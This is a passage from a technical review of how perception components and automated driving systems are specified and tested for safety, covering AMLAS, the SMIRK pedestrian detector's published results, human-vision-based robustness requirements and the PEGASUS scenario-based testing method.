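Wiesbrock makes the same point about skin colour. In his example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, so with equal numbers of each, the average is almost exactly at the limit. The system would fail if each group had its own limit, as each condition does in Kuwajima and colleagues' work, but testing this requires enough cases in every group.

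Weighting can also make the overall estimate less precise than the same number of random images would. If half of 10,000 images show conditions that make up 1% of driving, the estimate depends almost entirely on the other 5,000. If a condition has no images, weighting cannot produce an estimate of its miss rate.

### Probabilities for the whole ODD

Wiesbrock, of the German company ITPower Solutions, proposes adding probabilities to the ODD itself, which would supply the weights. He starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur and their properties. He uses it to divide all situations into classes and assigns each class a probability. Engineers can then draw test cases at random from these classes, or compare how often each class appears in a training set with its assigned probability.

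A complete table for the ten attributes would need more than a million probabilities. Wiesbrock instead asks experts for the distribution of each attribute by itself, which takes three numbers per attribute, or 30 in total. The experts also provide simple functions that describe how attributes influence each other, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. If the experts later add a range, they do not have to revise the whole table by hand.

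The functions matter because the figures of 20% for night, 10% for rain and 5% for children are, on their own, compatible with any joint share from 0% to 5%. An expert who says that children are less common at night has to decide how much less, and the required number of images depends on the answer. Wiesbrock suggests checking such assumptions against real statistics where they exist.

His main example is automatic train operation, with models of the track, signals and weather. It shows that engineers can write such a description in a manageable form. A customer could then object to a particular number, which is harder with a dataset that has unstated assumptions. But if the probabilities are wrong, randomly drawn test cases will be unrepresentative in the same way.

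### Filling the rare combinations

Oversampling means giving rare cases a larger share of the training data than they have on the road. The easiest method is to repeat existing images. If a team has 20 images of children on rainy nights and uses each of them 20 times, training gives these cases more weight, but the training data still contains only 20 such scenes, and the model may memorise them. Repeating images in the test set does not improve the estimate of the miss rate, because the 400 copies contain no more information than the 20 originals.

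The team can instead send cars out on rainy nights or stage scenes with actors and dummies. This produces new images but costs more, and staged scenes tend to resemble each other. A larger share of difficult cases in the dataset may also increase false alarms, for example if the detector learns to classify faint upright shapes in the rain as children.

Synthetic images come from a simulator or an image generator. A simulator can produce thousands of images of children in any light, and it also supplies the bounding boxes because each child's exact position is specified in the simulation. However, simulated rain may differ from real rain in ways that people overlook but that affect a detector. The detector may then do well on synthetic images of children and still miss real children, and only testing on real images can reveal this. Synthetic data therefore reduce the number of real images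 of rare cases that a team needs for training more than the number it needs for testing.

Rebalancing a dataset does not always help. Researchers in the MLEAP project tried two remedies for unbalanced data on a model that helps drones avoid collisions. EASA reports no clear improvement in the model's performance on new data, though it sees possible benefits for the model's stability. The model works with numbers, which are very different from camera images, so this result is only a reason to check whether rebalancing helps the pedestrian detector.

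### How well completeness can be measured

MLEAP also tested methods for measuring completeness and representativeness. The researchers reviewed more than 80 sources and identified over 15 factors that affect the two properties. They then tried selected methods on small datasets, larger ones and finally aviation tasks, including finding damage in photographs of aircraft.

None of the tools isolated the effect of even some of those factors. Most measure something related, such as how similar the samples are or how much the pixels vary, and an expert has to interpret the result. EASA considers the methods useful for organising an assessment and dismisses few of them, but finds none that works alone. The underlying difficulty, which Delseny and colleagues raised, is that nobody knows the true distribution of what the system will encounter.

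The collision-avoidance system for drones is an exception because its model has to reproduce a set of tables, and no such tables exist for streets. As EASA describes them, the tables have seven variables, such as the speeds of the two aircraft and the distance between them. They have about 600 million entries, but each variable has known limits, so engineers can find out exactly which parts of the domain the data cover.

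For the pedestrian detector, coverage is meaningful only relative to the ten attributes that the team chose. Suppose the dataset covers all 717 permitted pairs, and someone suggests an eleventh attribute for what the person is carrying: nothing, a bag, an umbrella or a large box. This adds 160 pairs. If everyone in the images has empty hands, the dataset covers only 40 of the new pairs, and coverage falls from 100% to 86% although the images have not changed. Without the new attribute, a detector that failed to recognise people carrying large boxes could have passed every test.

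Teams can look for missing attributes by examining the trained model's errors. EASA recommends using these errors to improve the dataset, in addition to deriving requirements from the ODD. If a detector misses several people but finds others in the same range of light and distance, an engineer can compare the images and may notice that the missed people are carrying large boxes. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that a tester search the dataset for harmful surprises, such as unforeseen correlations. Both methods need at least a few images in which the attribute varies. If nobody in the dataset carries a large box, someone who has observed the street has to suggest the attribute.

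## Deriving testable requirements for a perception component

A detector can miss people even if its training dataset meets every requirement on its contents. Engineers therefore also set requirements on the detector, written so that a test can show when they are not met. They start from the hazard and work towards the detector's output, choosing numerical values along the way.

### From the hazard to the detector

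Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York describe a six-stage method for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, then turn these into requirements on the model. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and integration into the vehicle. AMLAS begins only after someone has analysed the hazards and decided how much risk is acceptable.

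One of its examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At 50 metres, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. This requirement specifies no model or metric. In the second stage it becomes two performance requirements: the component must locate a person to within 5 pixels and must identify anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements extend these to a range of lighting conditions and to any pose.

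Hawkins and colleagues always ask for both kinds of requirement, and tie them to the outputs that matter for safety. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but an accuracy figure counts both errors equally. They also warn that a system developed to satisfy a single measure may pass its tests and still behave in unintended ways.

In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) add a check that every requirement on the subsystem has a matching requirement on the model, the data, or both. If the pedestrian detector has to work at 5 lux, for instance, the team needs a limit on its miss rate at 5 lux and enough images taken in that light.

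### Stopping distance and repeated misses

For the emergency braking system, physics supplies some of the numbers. The earlier calculation assumed a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, but engineers who want a margin for worn tyres might assume 6 m/s². With the same half-second delay, the stopping distance from 50 km/h is

6.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 23.0 metres.

The detector must report the person by the time the car is 23 metres away. At this speed, a camera that takes ten images a second gets a new one every 1.4 metres. The car reaches the person at about 15 km/h if the first detection comes one image late, and at about 21 km/h if it comes two images late.

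The original specification of 25 metres therefore leaves time for only one or two images. If the engineers want the detector to have five chances, it has to work from

23.0 + 4 × 1.4 = 28.6 metres.

Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in all five images is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are fully correlated, so that a person missed in one image is missed in all of them, the chance is 1 in 10. The miss rate per image is 10% in both cases, but the detector fails to report a person in time 10,000 times as often when the misses are fully correlated.

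Even a little correlation between misses makes the first figure far too optimistic. Suppose the detector never finds 2% of people, perhaps because of their clothing, and independently misses the others in 8.2% of images. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but it misses about 1 in 50 people in all five images.

This is why an average accuracy is not a safety requirement. It doesn't determine how often the car will fail to brake for someone. A requirement on whole encounters is much closer to the hazard:

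| Step | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a person in its path. |
| System safety requirement | On a dry road at up to 50 km/h, the car stops before it reaches anyone who has been in view since it was 29 metres away. |
| Performance requirement | In 99% of encounters, the detector reports the person in at least one of the five images taken between 29 and 23 metres. |
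| Robustness requirement | The same limit applies separately to each level of light, posture and type of clothing. |
| Pass criterion | No failures in 299 independent encounters for each of these conditions. |

A detector that fails in 1% of encounters has about a 5% chance of completing 299 encounters without a failure. At the same 5% level, testing against a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

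The 99% in the table is a human choice, not a result of physics. Someone has to decide how many people the car may fail to stop for, and whether to count on the driver to brake for some of them. The designers also have to decide how many detections should trigger the brakes. Requiring two means the car will brake for fewer shadows, but even if misses are independent, the chance of failing to brake for a person rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

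### The requirements for SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to a complete system and publishes the requirements, data and test results. In SMIRK, a simulated radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A pedestrian detector then processes the camera image, and if it finds a person, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the image passes this check, which is part of what the developers call a safety cage.

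The hazard analysis found two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. This helps to explain why the limit on misses is 7%, while the detector may raise false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

The developers kept the ODD small so that they could finish the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The robustness requirements cover people of any size and appearance, but only in upright poses. Readers can therefore see that the requirements exclude a man kneeling to change a tyre.

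At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80 metres in several requirements. The accuracy limit has a weaker basis. SMIRK requires 93% within 80 metres, a figure its developers took from the AMLAS example, where it was only an illustration. They checked that it was feasible and that the system worked with it in simulation, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

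### The test results

A separate team tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images. The people in them were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The other objects were cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
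| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% (3% in the test) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false alarms both here and in an earlier internal test, where the rate was 0.42%. It mistook cones, spheres and pyramids for people, but the safety cage rejected all of these shapes. Most of the remaining false alarms were boxes around real people, for whom braking would have been correct. The scoring counted these boxes as false alarms because they overlapped the true ones by less than half.

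In the last row, the written requirement allows only 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but the developers tested against 3%. With the safety cage, SMIRK had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written.

The cage also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the road worker. The training data contained only three people, in casual and business clothes, so his working clothes probably made him look like an anomaly. His miss rate within 50 metres, calculated from the published counts, is about 9%. SMIRK meets the 7% limit on average, but if the limit had applied to each person separately, SMIRK would have failed it for the person most likely to be standing in the road. In the system tests, however, the car avoided him in all four scenarios in which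 he appeared.

SMIRK's misses were also far from independent. Without the cage, the detector missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about three five-image sequences would have contained two or more of them, but 201 did. Many of the misses involved people cut off by the edge of the image, whom the detector missed 16% of the time. A person entering the picture stays near its edge for several images, so the misses come in runs. Consecutive real images vary more than simulated ones, so misses may cluster less on a real road, but it would be unwise to assume they are independent.

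For the complete system, the developers divided the conditions into ranges and got 2,430 combinations, from which they chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car hit the pedestrian in two:

| | First collision | Second collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting distance | 20 m | 15 m |
| Initial speed of the car | 16 m/s | 11 m/s |
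| Speed at impact | 15.99 m/s | 3.11 m/s |
| Stopping distance by the formula above | 29.3 m | 15.6 m |

On these assumptions, no detector could have prevented either collision. The first result is still odd, because even if a person runs towards the car, it has about a second to brake hard, which should reduce its speed by a few metres per second.

Both scenarios count as passes because SMIRK's top-level requirement is to start braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In Jackson's terms, this requirement describes the machine's behavior rather than what should be true in the street. To require that the car not hit anyone, the developers would have had to state the minimum distance at which a pedestrian first becomes visible.

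The 13 scenarios with simple shapes caused no ghost braking, and SMIRK also passed when the developers varied the numbers in all 38 scenarios by up to 10%. But the developers acknowledge that the objects other than pedestrians that they put in the simulator vary very little, so the low rate of false alarms is weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on a street with litter bins, posters and dogs.

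### Requirements based on human vision

A robustness requirement has to specify how much frost, blur or darkness a detector should tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base this range on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's decision either. These requirements do not need a definition of a pedestrian, which Salay and Czarnecki had earlier shown is hard to write.

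Hu and colleagues first needed a common scale for different kinds of change. They used an existing measure of image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when an altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. They defined visual change as

Δ = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the image.

About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant said whether it showed a car. The researchers used eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same image.

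The researchers sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost this was 0.84, for defocus blur 0.98 and for colour changes only 0.48. These thresholds lead to two requirements:

- Up to the threshold, the model's accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Up to a second threshold, found in a similar way, the model must keep the same answer when the image changes.

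The second requirement needs no labels, so a team could apply it to any recording from the road. But the thresholds are valid only for a particular task and type of image, so an engineer working on the pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with pictures of streets and people.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Failing did not necessarily mean that a classifier performed poorly. ResNet-50, for example, classified 99.5% of the original images correctly, and noise reduced its accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points. But the statistical test required a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which here is 1.0 percentage point, so the model would have needed to score 100.5% on the noisy images to pass, which is impossible.

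The size of the drop is more informative. It was about half a point or less for the models trained on ImageNet but reached 8 points for those trained on small, blurry pictures. The method also revealed weaknesses that a standard benchmark had missed. One model ranked first of seven on the benchmark for image compression but fifth when tested over the range of compression that people tolerate.

One objection is that human vision is a poor standard for a car. Drivers fail to see people in dark clothing at night, and the requirement does not apply beyond the point where human performance drops. A detector that stopped working at that point would pass, even though the car must still avoid hitting anyone and another sensor might have detected the person. The standard may also be too strict in other respects, since a car with good radar may not need a camera that copes with as much frost as a human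 can. Hu and colleagues accept that human performance may seem too hard to match, but suggest that training on suitably altered images could help.

The experiment also differs from driving. A driver usually looks at the road for longer than 200 milliseconds and can slow down when visibility is poor.

A further limitation is that both requirements are relative. In an example from the study, a model recognises one of three original pictures and a third of the brightened ones, so it satisfies the first requirement despite an accuracy of 33%. The method is useful for deciding how much frost or blur to include in a test, but the team still needs an absolute limit on misses.

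### Objects that can affect the car

Most people in a street scene are in no danger from the car. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a zone around the vehicle that contains every object it could soon collide with, and requires the system to detect at least the closest object in each lane within that zone. The paper also describes a monitor that runs alongside the main perception system and checks for objects the main system has missed. The monitor only has to detect that an object is present, without an accurate bounding box.

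Engineers can calculate such a zone for the pedestrian detector. A car at 50 km/h covers 23 metres in about 1.7 seconds. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 6.6 metres in that time, so at 23 metres the detector has to find people up to 6.6 metres to either side of the car's path. At 50 metres, the limit is about 14 metres. If a test set contains 1,000 people and the detector misses 20, its overall miss rate is 2%. But if 50 of the people are inside the zone and all 20 misses are among them, the relevant miss rate, for people inside the zone, is 40%.

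The zone depends on assumptions about how people move. An e-scooter at 25 km/h covers 11.5 metres in the same 1.7 seconds, so a zone designed for runners would exclude some riders who could collide with the car. The rule about the closest object also has a weakness. If a van changes lane, the person in front of it becomes the closest object, and a detector that had ignored this person has lost several images it could have used to detect them.

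*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) gives objects different weights instead of drawing a boundary. It calculates a single safety score from the objects' speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage that a collision could cause.

*EPSM* (2025) shows the difference this can make. As a car approaches a junction, its perception system misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 images, the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1-score, a common measure that combines misses and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects the other objects well.

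A development team could use such a score to find the most dangerous errors in a large test set. The score is harder to use as a pass criterion, because the example does not establish which score is safe enough, and the result depends on the chosen weights. The test also needs ground truth, since nobody can weight a missed vehicle without knowing it was there.

### Properties of detections over time

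Some errors are visible in the detector's output alone. If the box around a person in the middle of the road disappears for a tenth of a second and then returns, the detector has probably made a mistake, because a person cannot leave and come back that quickly. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a logic for precisely stating the properties that such errors violate, including where objects are and how their positions change over time.

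In simplified notation, a property for the pedestrian detector might be

□ ( pedestrian(b) ∧ inside(b) → ○ ∃c ( pedestrian(c) ∧ overlap(b, c) ≥ 0.3 ) )

The square means "in every image" and the circle means "in the next image". The formula requires that if box b contains a pedestrian and lies well inside the picture, the next image has a pedestrian box c that overlaps b by at least 30%. The formula doesn't define a pedestrian or require any labels, but engineers would have to add an exception for people who walk behind a parked van.

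A program can check recorded drives against such formulas. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a part of their logic for which checking time grows only polynomially, so checking long recordings remains practical. The checks run after the drive, so they do not protect anyone during it.

Testing this property is a good way to find isolated misses. A detector that independently misses a person in 10% of images would violate it in about 60% of sequences of ten images. But the detector with fully correlated misses, which is more dangerous, would never violate it, because the people it misses never have a box that could disappear.

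Engineers can partly solve this by comparing sensors. They might require that whenever the radar tracks an object in the car's path for five images, the camera produces at least one box in the same place. This would reveal when the camera misses a road worker in all five images, provided the radar tracks him. It would also flag every litter bin in the car's path, so someone would have to review the results. With ground truth, engineers can use the logic to express stronger requirements, such as SMIRK's limit on misses in five consecutive images.

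### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model calculates a path, or commands for steering and braking, directly from sensor data. It does not have to produce a list of pedestrians as an intermediate step. Without such a list, a team can't measure the model's miss rate, and limits on bounding boxes and position errors don't apply. Some designs output boxes as a by-product, but a correct box does not show that the model will brake for the person inside it.

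AMLAS is less suited to driving models. Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, particularly classification, where engineers can state the right output for each image. A driving model may have several acceptable outputs. For example, if a person steps into the road, the car might brake or steer around them.

In Jackson's relation, S now covers everything from the pixels to the brakes. The system safety requirement in the earlier table remains testable because it depends only on whether the car stops before reaching the person. Engineers can run encounters in a simulator, using a scenario database if available, and apply the same pass criterion of 299 encounters without a failure for each condition. These tests are also useful for a car with a separate detector, because correlated misses make it impossible to calculate the risk from a per-image miss rate.

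Some of the other methods also apply to driving models. Hu and colleagues' second requirement uses a measure of distance between two outputs, and engineers can choose the measure to suit the task. For a driving model, they could use the difference in braking force and require that a little frost on the image hardly changes the force. They can also use temporal logic to describe the car's behaviour, for example that it must be slowing down within half a second of a person entering its path. A simulator can check this because it tracks the person's position.

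These tests make it harder to find the cause of a failure. When SMIRK missed the road worker, the results for the detector and the safety cage showed that the cage was responsible. If an end-to-end model fails to stop for him, engineers need further experiments to find out whether the cause was his clothing, an error in judging distance or a late braking command.

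## Scenario-based testing in PEGASUS and its successors

PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019, developed a way to choose which encounters to test for automated driving on motorways. Its 17 partners included five carmakers and the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and it cost about €34.5 million, according to Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*. The partners wanted an alternative to the most obvious safety test, which is to drive the car a long way and count the crashes.

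### How far a car would have to drive

Suppose that the chance of a death in any one mile is p and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

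p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also why the pedestrian detector needed about 300 failure-free encounters to meet a limit of 1%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to American roads. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its developers would need

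3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, because it would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during that driving. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to measure their rates.

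*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which range from 5 to 30 billion miles, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula above.

A better objection is that a large fleet accumulates miles quickly. However, a manufacturer with such a fleet on the road has already released the product, so this evidence comes too late for the decision to release it. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. If the manufacturer then retrains the detector, it also has to argue that the miles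 driven with the old version still count.

### Requirements for a motorway chauffeur

PEGASUS used a single example, a Level 3 "highway chauffeur" that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic in a jam, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. The partners first wrote a description of what it should do. Speh, Brade and colleagues, in *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on the project, list mistakes that came up when Bosch's engineers discussed this description:

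| Early version | Problem |
|---|---|
| The car always stays in the middle of its lane. | It may need to move over slightly when it passes another vehicle. |
| The car recognises a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder by its warning triangle. | The driver may not have put one out. |
| The car knows that the road is wet because the wipers or the rain sensor are on. | A driver who is not driving will not turn on the wipers, and the rain sensor is not reliable enough. |
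| The car measures its grip in a bend and chooses a safe speed. | If the grip turns out to be too low, it is too late to slow down. |

For the last two, the revised description relies on information sent to the car from the roadside. The engineers also added a requirement that the car obey traffic lights in front of tunnels. Its omission was a specification gap, whereas the entries in the table are wrong requirements or false assumptions. People who knew the motorway and the sensors could find all of these problems without a simulator or a test track.

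### Recorded and expert-made scenarios

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) distinguishes two sources of scenarios. Experts can write them from specifications, standards and accident data, or a program can extract them from recorded traffic. PEGASUS used both. Its recordings came from test drives, driving simulators, long-term studies of ordinary drivers and accident databases.

Zlocki (2019) describes another source, highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, with 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 km of driving. The drivers do not know that anyone is watching, and from above one vehicle rarely hides another. But each vehicle is in view for only about 400 metres, so the recordings seldom show how a dangerous situation built up. They also contain hardly any crashes. At the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 45,000 km of driving would include about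 0.05 crashes. A project that relies on recordings therefore also needs accident data.

A program converts the recordings to a common format and compares each event with the scenarios already in a database. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains that an event belongs to an existing scenario if its values fall inside that scenario's ranges, and that otherwise engineers can create a new one. A tester can later retrieve a single event, such as a car braking sharply in front of another, and reproduce it in a simulator, as Weber (2018) shows. Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, who described the database in 2017, wanted it to reduce the testing needed before release.

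### The layer model

To keep the descriptions comparable, PEGASUS divides each scenario into layers. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) lists six, and the last column applies them to a car that cuts in on a motorway:

| Layer | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | three straight lanes |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure | signs, crash barriers |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | none; elsewhere, roadworks |
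| 4 | Objects and their movements | the automated car and a slower car that changes lane |
| 5 | Environment | dry, daylight |
| 6 | Digital information | mobile reception |

Earlier versions, including the one Weber presented, had only the first five layers. The layers can also be used to describe ODDs, which Felske and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives manufacturers, regulators and test organisations a shared vocabulary. However, because the ODD and the tests are then based on the same layers, a condition that fits none of them is likely to be missing from both.

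### A cut-in at three levels of abstraction

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives the usual definitions of the scenario levels, which come from Menzel and colleagues. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives parameter ranges, and a concrete scenario gives exact values.

The functional scenario might be: "On a straight, dry motorway, a slower car moves into the automated car's lane a short distance ahead." The ranges and values below are illustrative:

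| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 85 to 130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 45 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the line | 5 to 50 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6.5 s | 3 s |
| Braking by the other car afterwards | 0 to 4.5 m/s² | 0 |

If engineers test ten evenly spaced values of each parameter, they need

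10⁵ = 100,000 runs.

At 30 seconds a run, this takes one computer about five weeks, which is still feasible. But the number of runs grows tenfold with each new parameter. Form's own example, in which the car approaches the end of a traffic jam on a bend in the rain, has ten parameters. Ten values of each would require ten billion runs, or about 9,500 years on the same computer.

The ranges also need to be chosen carefully. In Form's example, the raindrops are 20 to 100 micrometres across, which is the size of drops in fog or very fine drizzle. ASAM's definition of heavy rain requires drops larger than 1 mm. The example is from a slide and only illustrates the format, but a team that copied it could cover every value in the range without ever testing the car in ordinary rain.

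### Sampling and searching

Most of the 100,000 cut-ins are uninteresting. The braking formula from the pedestrian example gives the smallest gap at which the automated car can avoid a collision, if v is now the difference in speed and the other car does not brake:

v·t + v²/2a

With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling 30 km/h faster than the other car needs a gap of 9.1 metres to avoid a collision. The gap in the concrete scenario is 20 metres, so the car passes the test easily. A collision is unavoidable in only nine of the 100 combinations of gap and speed difference. The formula does not include the car's own speed, so engineers could test fewer values of that speed as long as the other car does not brake.

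One way to reduce the number of runs is to draw cut-ins at random, with the frequencies that occur in traffic. If the car handles 3,000 of them without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than 0.1% of cut-ins. This estimate is useful, but most of the runs are easy.

The alternative is to search for critical cases with an optimisation program, which changes the gap and the speeds after each run to reduce the closest distance between the cars. It soon reaches small gaps and large speed differences, and can then add runs with gaps between 5 and 10 metres, where the result changes from a collision to a near miss.

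A search finds failures faster but no longer estimates how often they occur. Suppose the program makes 1,000 runs and spends half of them on a corner of the parameter space that contains 1% of real cut-ins. The car fails in 100 of these 500 runs and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 10%, but weighted by frequency it is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.2%.

The zero failure rate is also uncertain. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, which would raise the total to about 0.8%, four times the estimate. The search produced the weakest evidence for the most common cut-ins.

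The measure that guides the search adds another bias. A search for small distances between cars will miss cases where the automated car brakes hard on an empty road. It may also produce failures that could not happen on a real road, because they depend on errors in the simulator, such as tyres that lose grip too early.

Speh and colleagues found the same problem in how PEGASUS filtered its recordings. The filter uses a criticality measure to pick out situations that were dangerous for human drivers. Risks that automation creates begin in situations that are not critical, so the filter would discard them. For example, the shadow of a bridge might make an automated car brake. They conclude that engineers should not use the filter to find such risks and have to analyse the system instead.

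### Simulator, track and road

PEGASUS divides the tests among three places, including simulation and the test track. Engineers simulate all the logical scenarios, using a program to vary the parameters. On the test track, they run a selection of tests on the complete car, including critical cases from the simulator and standard tests that regulations require, and compare the results with the simulation.

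The road tests are not directly linked to the list of scenarios. The engineers specify the route, the weather and the time of day, but otherwise the car meets whatever is there. In Form's diagram, an arrow labelled "surprises" leads from the road tests back to the database. Recordings from track and road can also go into the simulator as new scenarios.

Each test needs a pass criterion, and the results contribute to a safety argument. The PEGASUS safety argument gives reasons to believe that the test method is suitable for motorways. Speh and colleagues report that some partners mistook it for an argument that a particular car is safe. A manufacturer would still have to make that argument for its own car.

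### What PEGASUS could not calculate

The project's partners had hoped to express the safety of an automated car in a way that could be compared with human driving. Speh and colleagues report that the partners realized no single number would do this, because they could not guarantee that the list of scenarios was complete or determine how often a concrete scenario occurs. Without these frequencies, test results cannot give a number of accidents per kilometre.

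Their report splits the risk into three factors. In standard notation:

P(accident) = P(potentially critical) × P(critical | potentially critical) × P(accident | critical)

Testing cut-ins one at a time helps estimate the last factor. The other two depend on how the car drives the rest of the time, and recordings of human drivers can give misleading estimates of them. An automated car that keeps the legal distance leaves a larger gap ahead, so more drivers will probably cut in. If it meets twice as many critical cut-ins as a human driver, it has to crash in them at half the rate to be equally safe.

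Human drivers also prevent many critical situations by looking ahead, for instance by slowing down when a car in the next lane catches up with a lorry. Nobody knows how many accidents this avoids, so nobody can say how well an automated car would have to do it.

Speh and colleagues also examined eight parts of the method for two kinds of weakness. They call the first unused evidence, where nobody ran a test that might have exposed a failure. The second is an unfounded argument, where a test result supports less than the engineers claim. For example, the car might avoid the engineers' simplified reconstruction of an accident but not the real accident.

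For the claim that an automated car avoids accidents that people cause, seven of the eight parts could leave evidence unused and seven could lead to unfounded arguments. The report's table shows the scenario selection step as free of the second weakness, but according to a later passage, this step can also lead to unfounded arguments if the selected scenario doesn't represent the ones left out. Engineers from a single company judged the ratings, but that company had helped develop the method and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

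Speh and colleagues think that engineers can reduce one of the two weaknesses, unused evidence, as they gain experience with the method. They do not accept this for the other, unfounded arguments, and would not allow anyone to use the method to release a car until these have been dealt with. Among other remedies, they suggest that engineers use the scenarios left out by the selection step when they vary the tests. Engineers could also take a system with a known fault and check that the scenario designed to reveal the fault does so.

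### The German successors

PEGASUS covered motorways, where traffic moves in one direction and pedestrians are rare. Two German projects, both described in *From safety argumentation to an assurance framework* (Mosebach, 2022), extended the work to cities. SET Level (2019 to 2022) built an open architecture for simulation, and VVM (2019 to 2023) developed the safety argument and the methods for supporting it.

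Urban scenarios have many more combinations to test. A junction with one cyclist, one pedestrian and one turning car needs 12 parameters if each road user is described by position, speed, direction and starting time, not counting those that describe the junction itself. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter would take 10¹² runs.

VVM therefore put more effort into understanding why traffic becomes dangerous. *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family* (Galbas, 2020) presents criticality analysis as a core element of the safety argument. Engineers look for features that many dangerous situations share, such as a parked van that hides a child, and try to explain how each feature leads to harm. They can then design tests around the hidden child instead of every possible arrangement of the street. This reduces the number of scenarios if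 the explanation is right, but a feature nobody has linked to danger will get little attention.

### Japan, ISO 34502 and the EU

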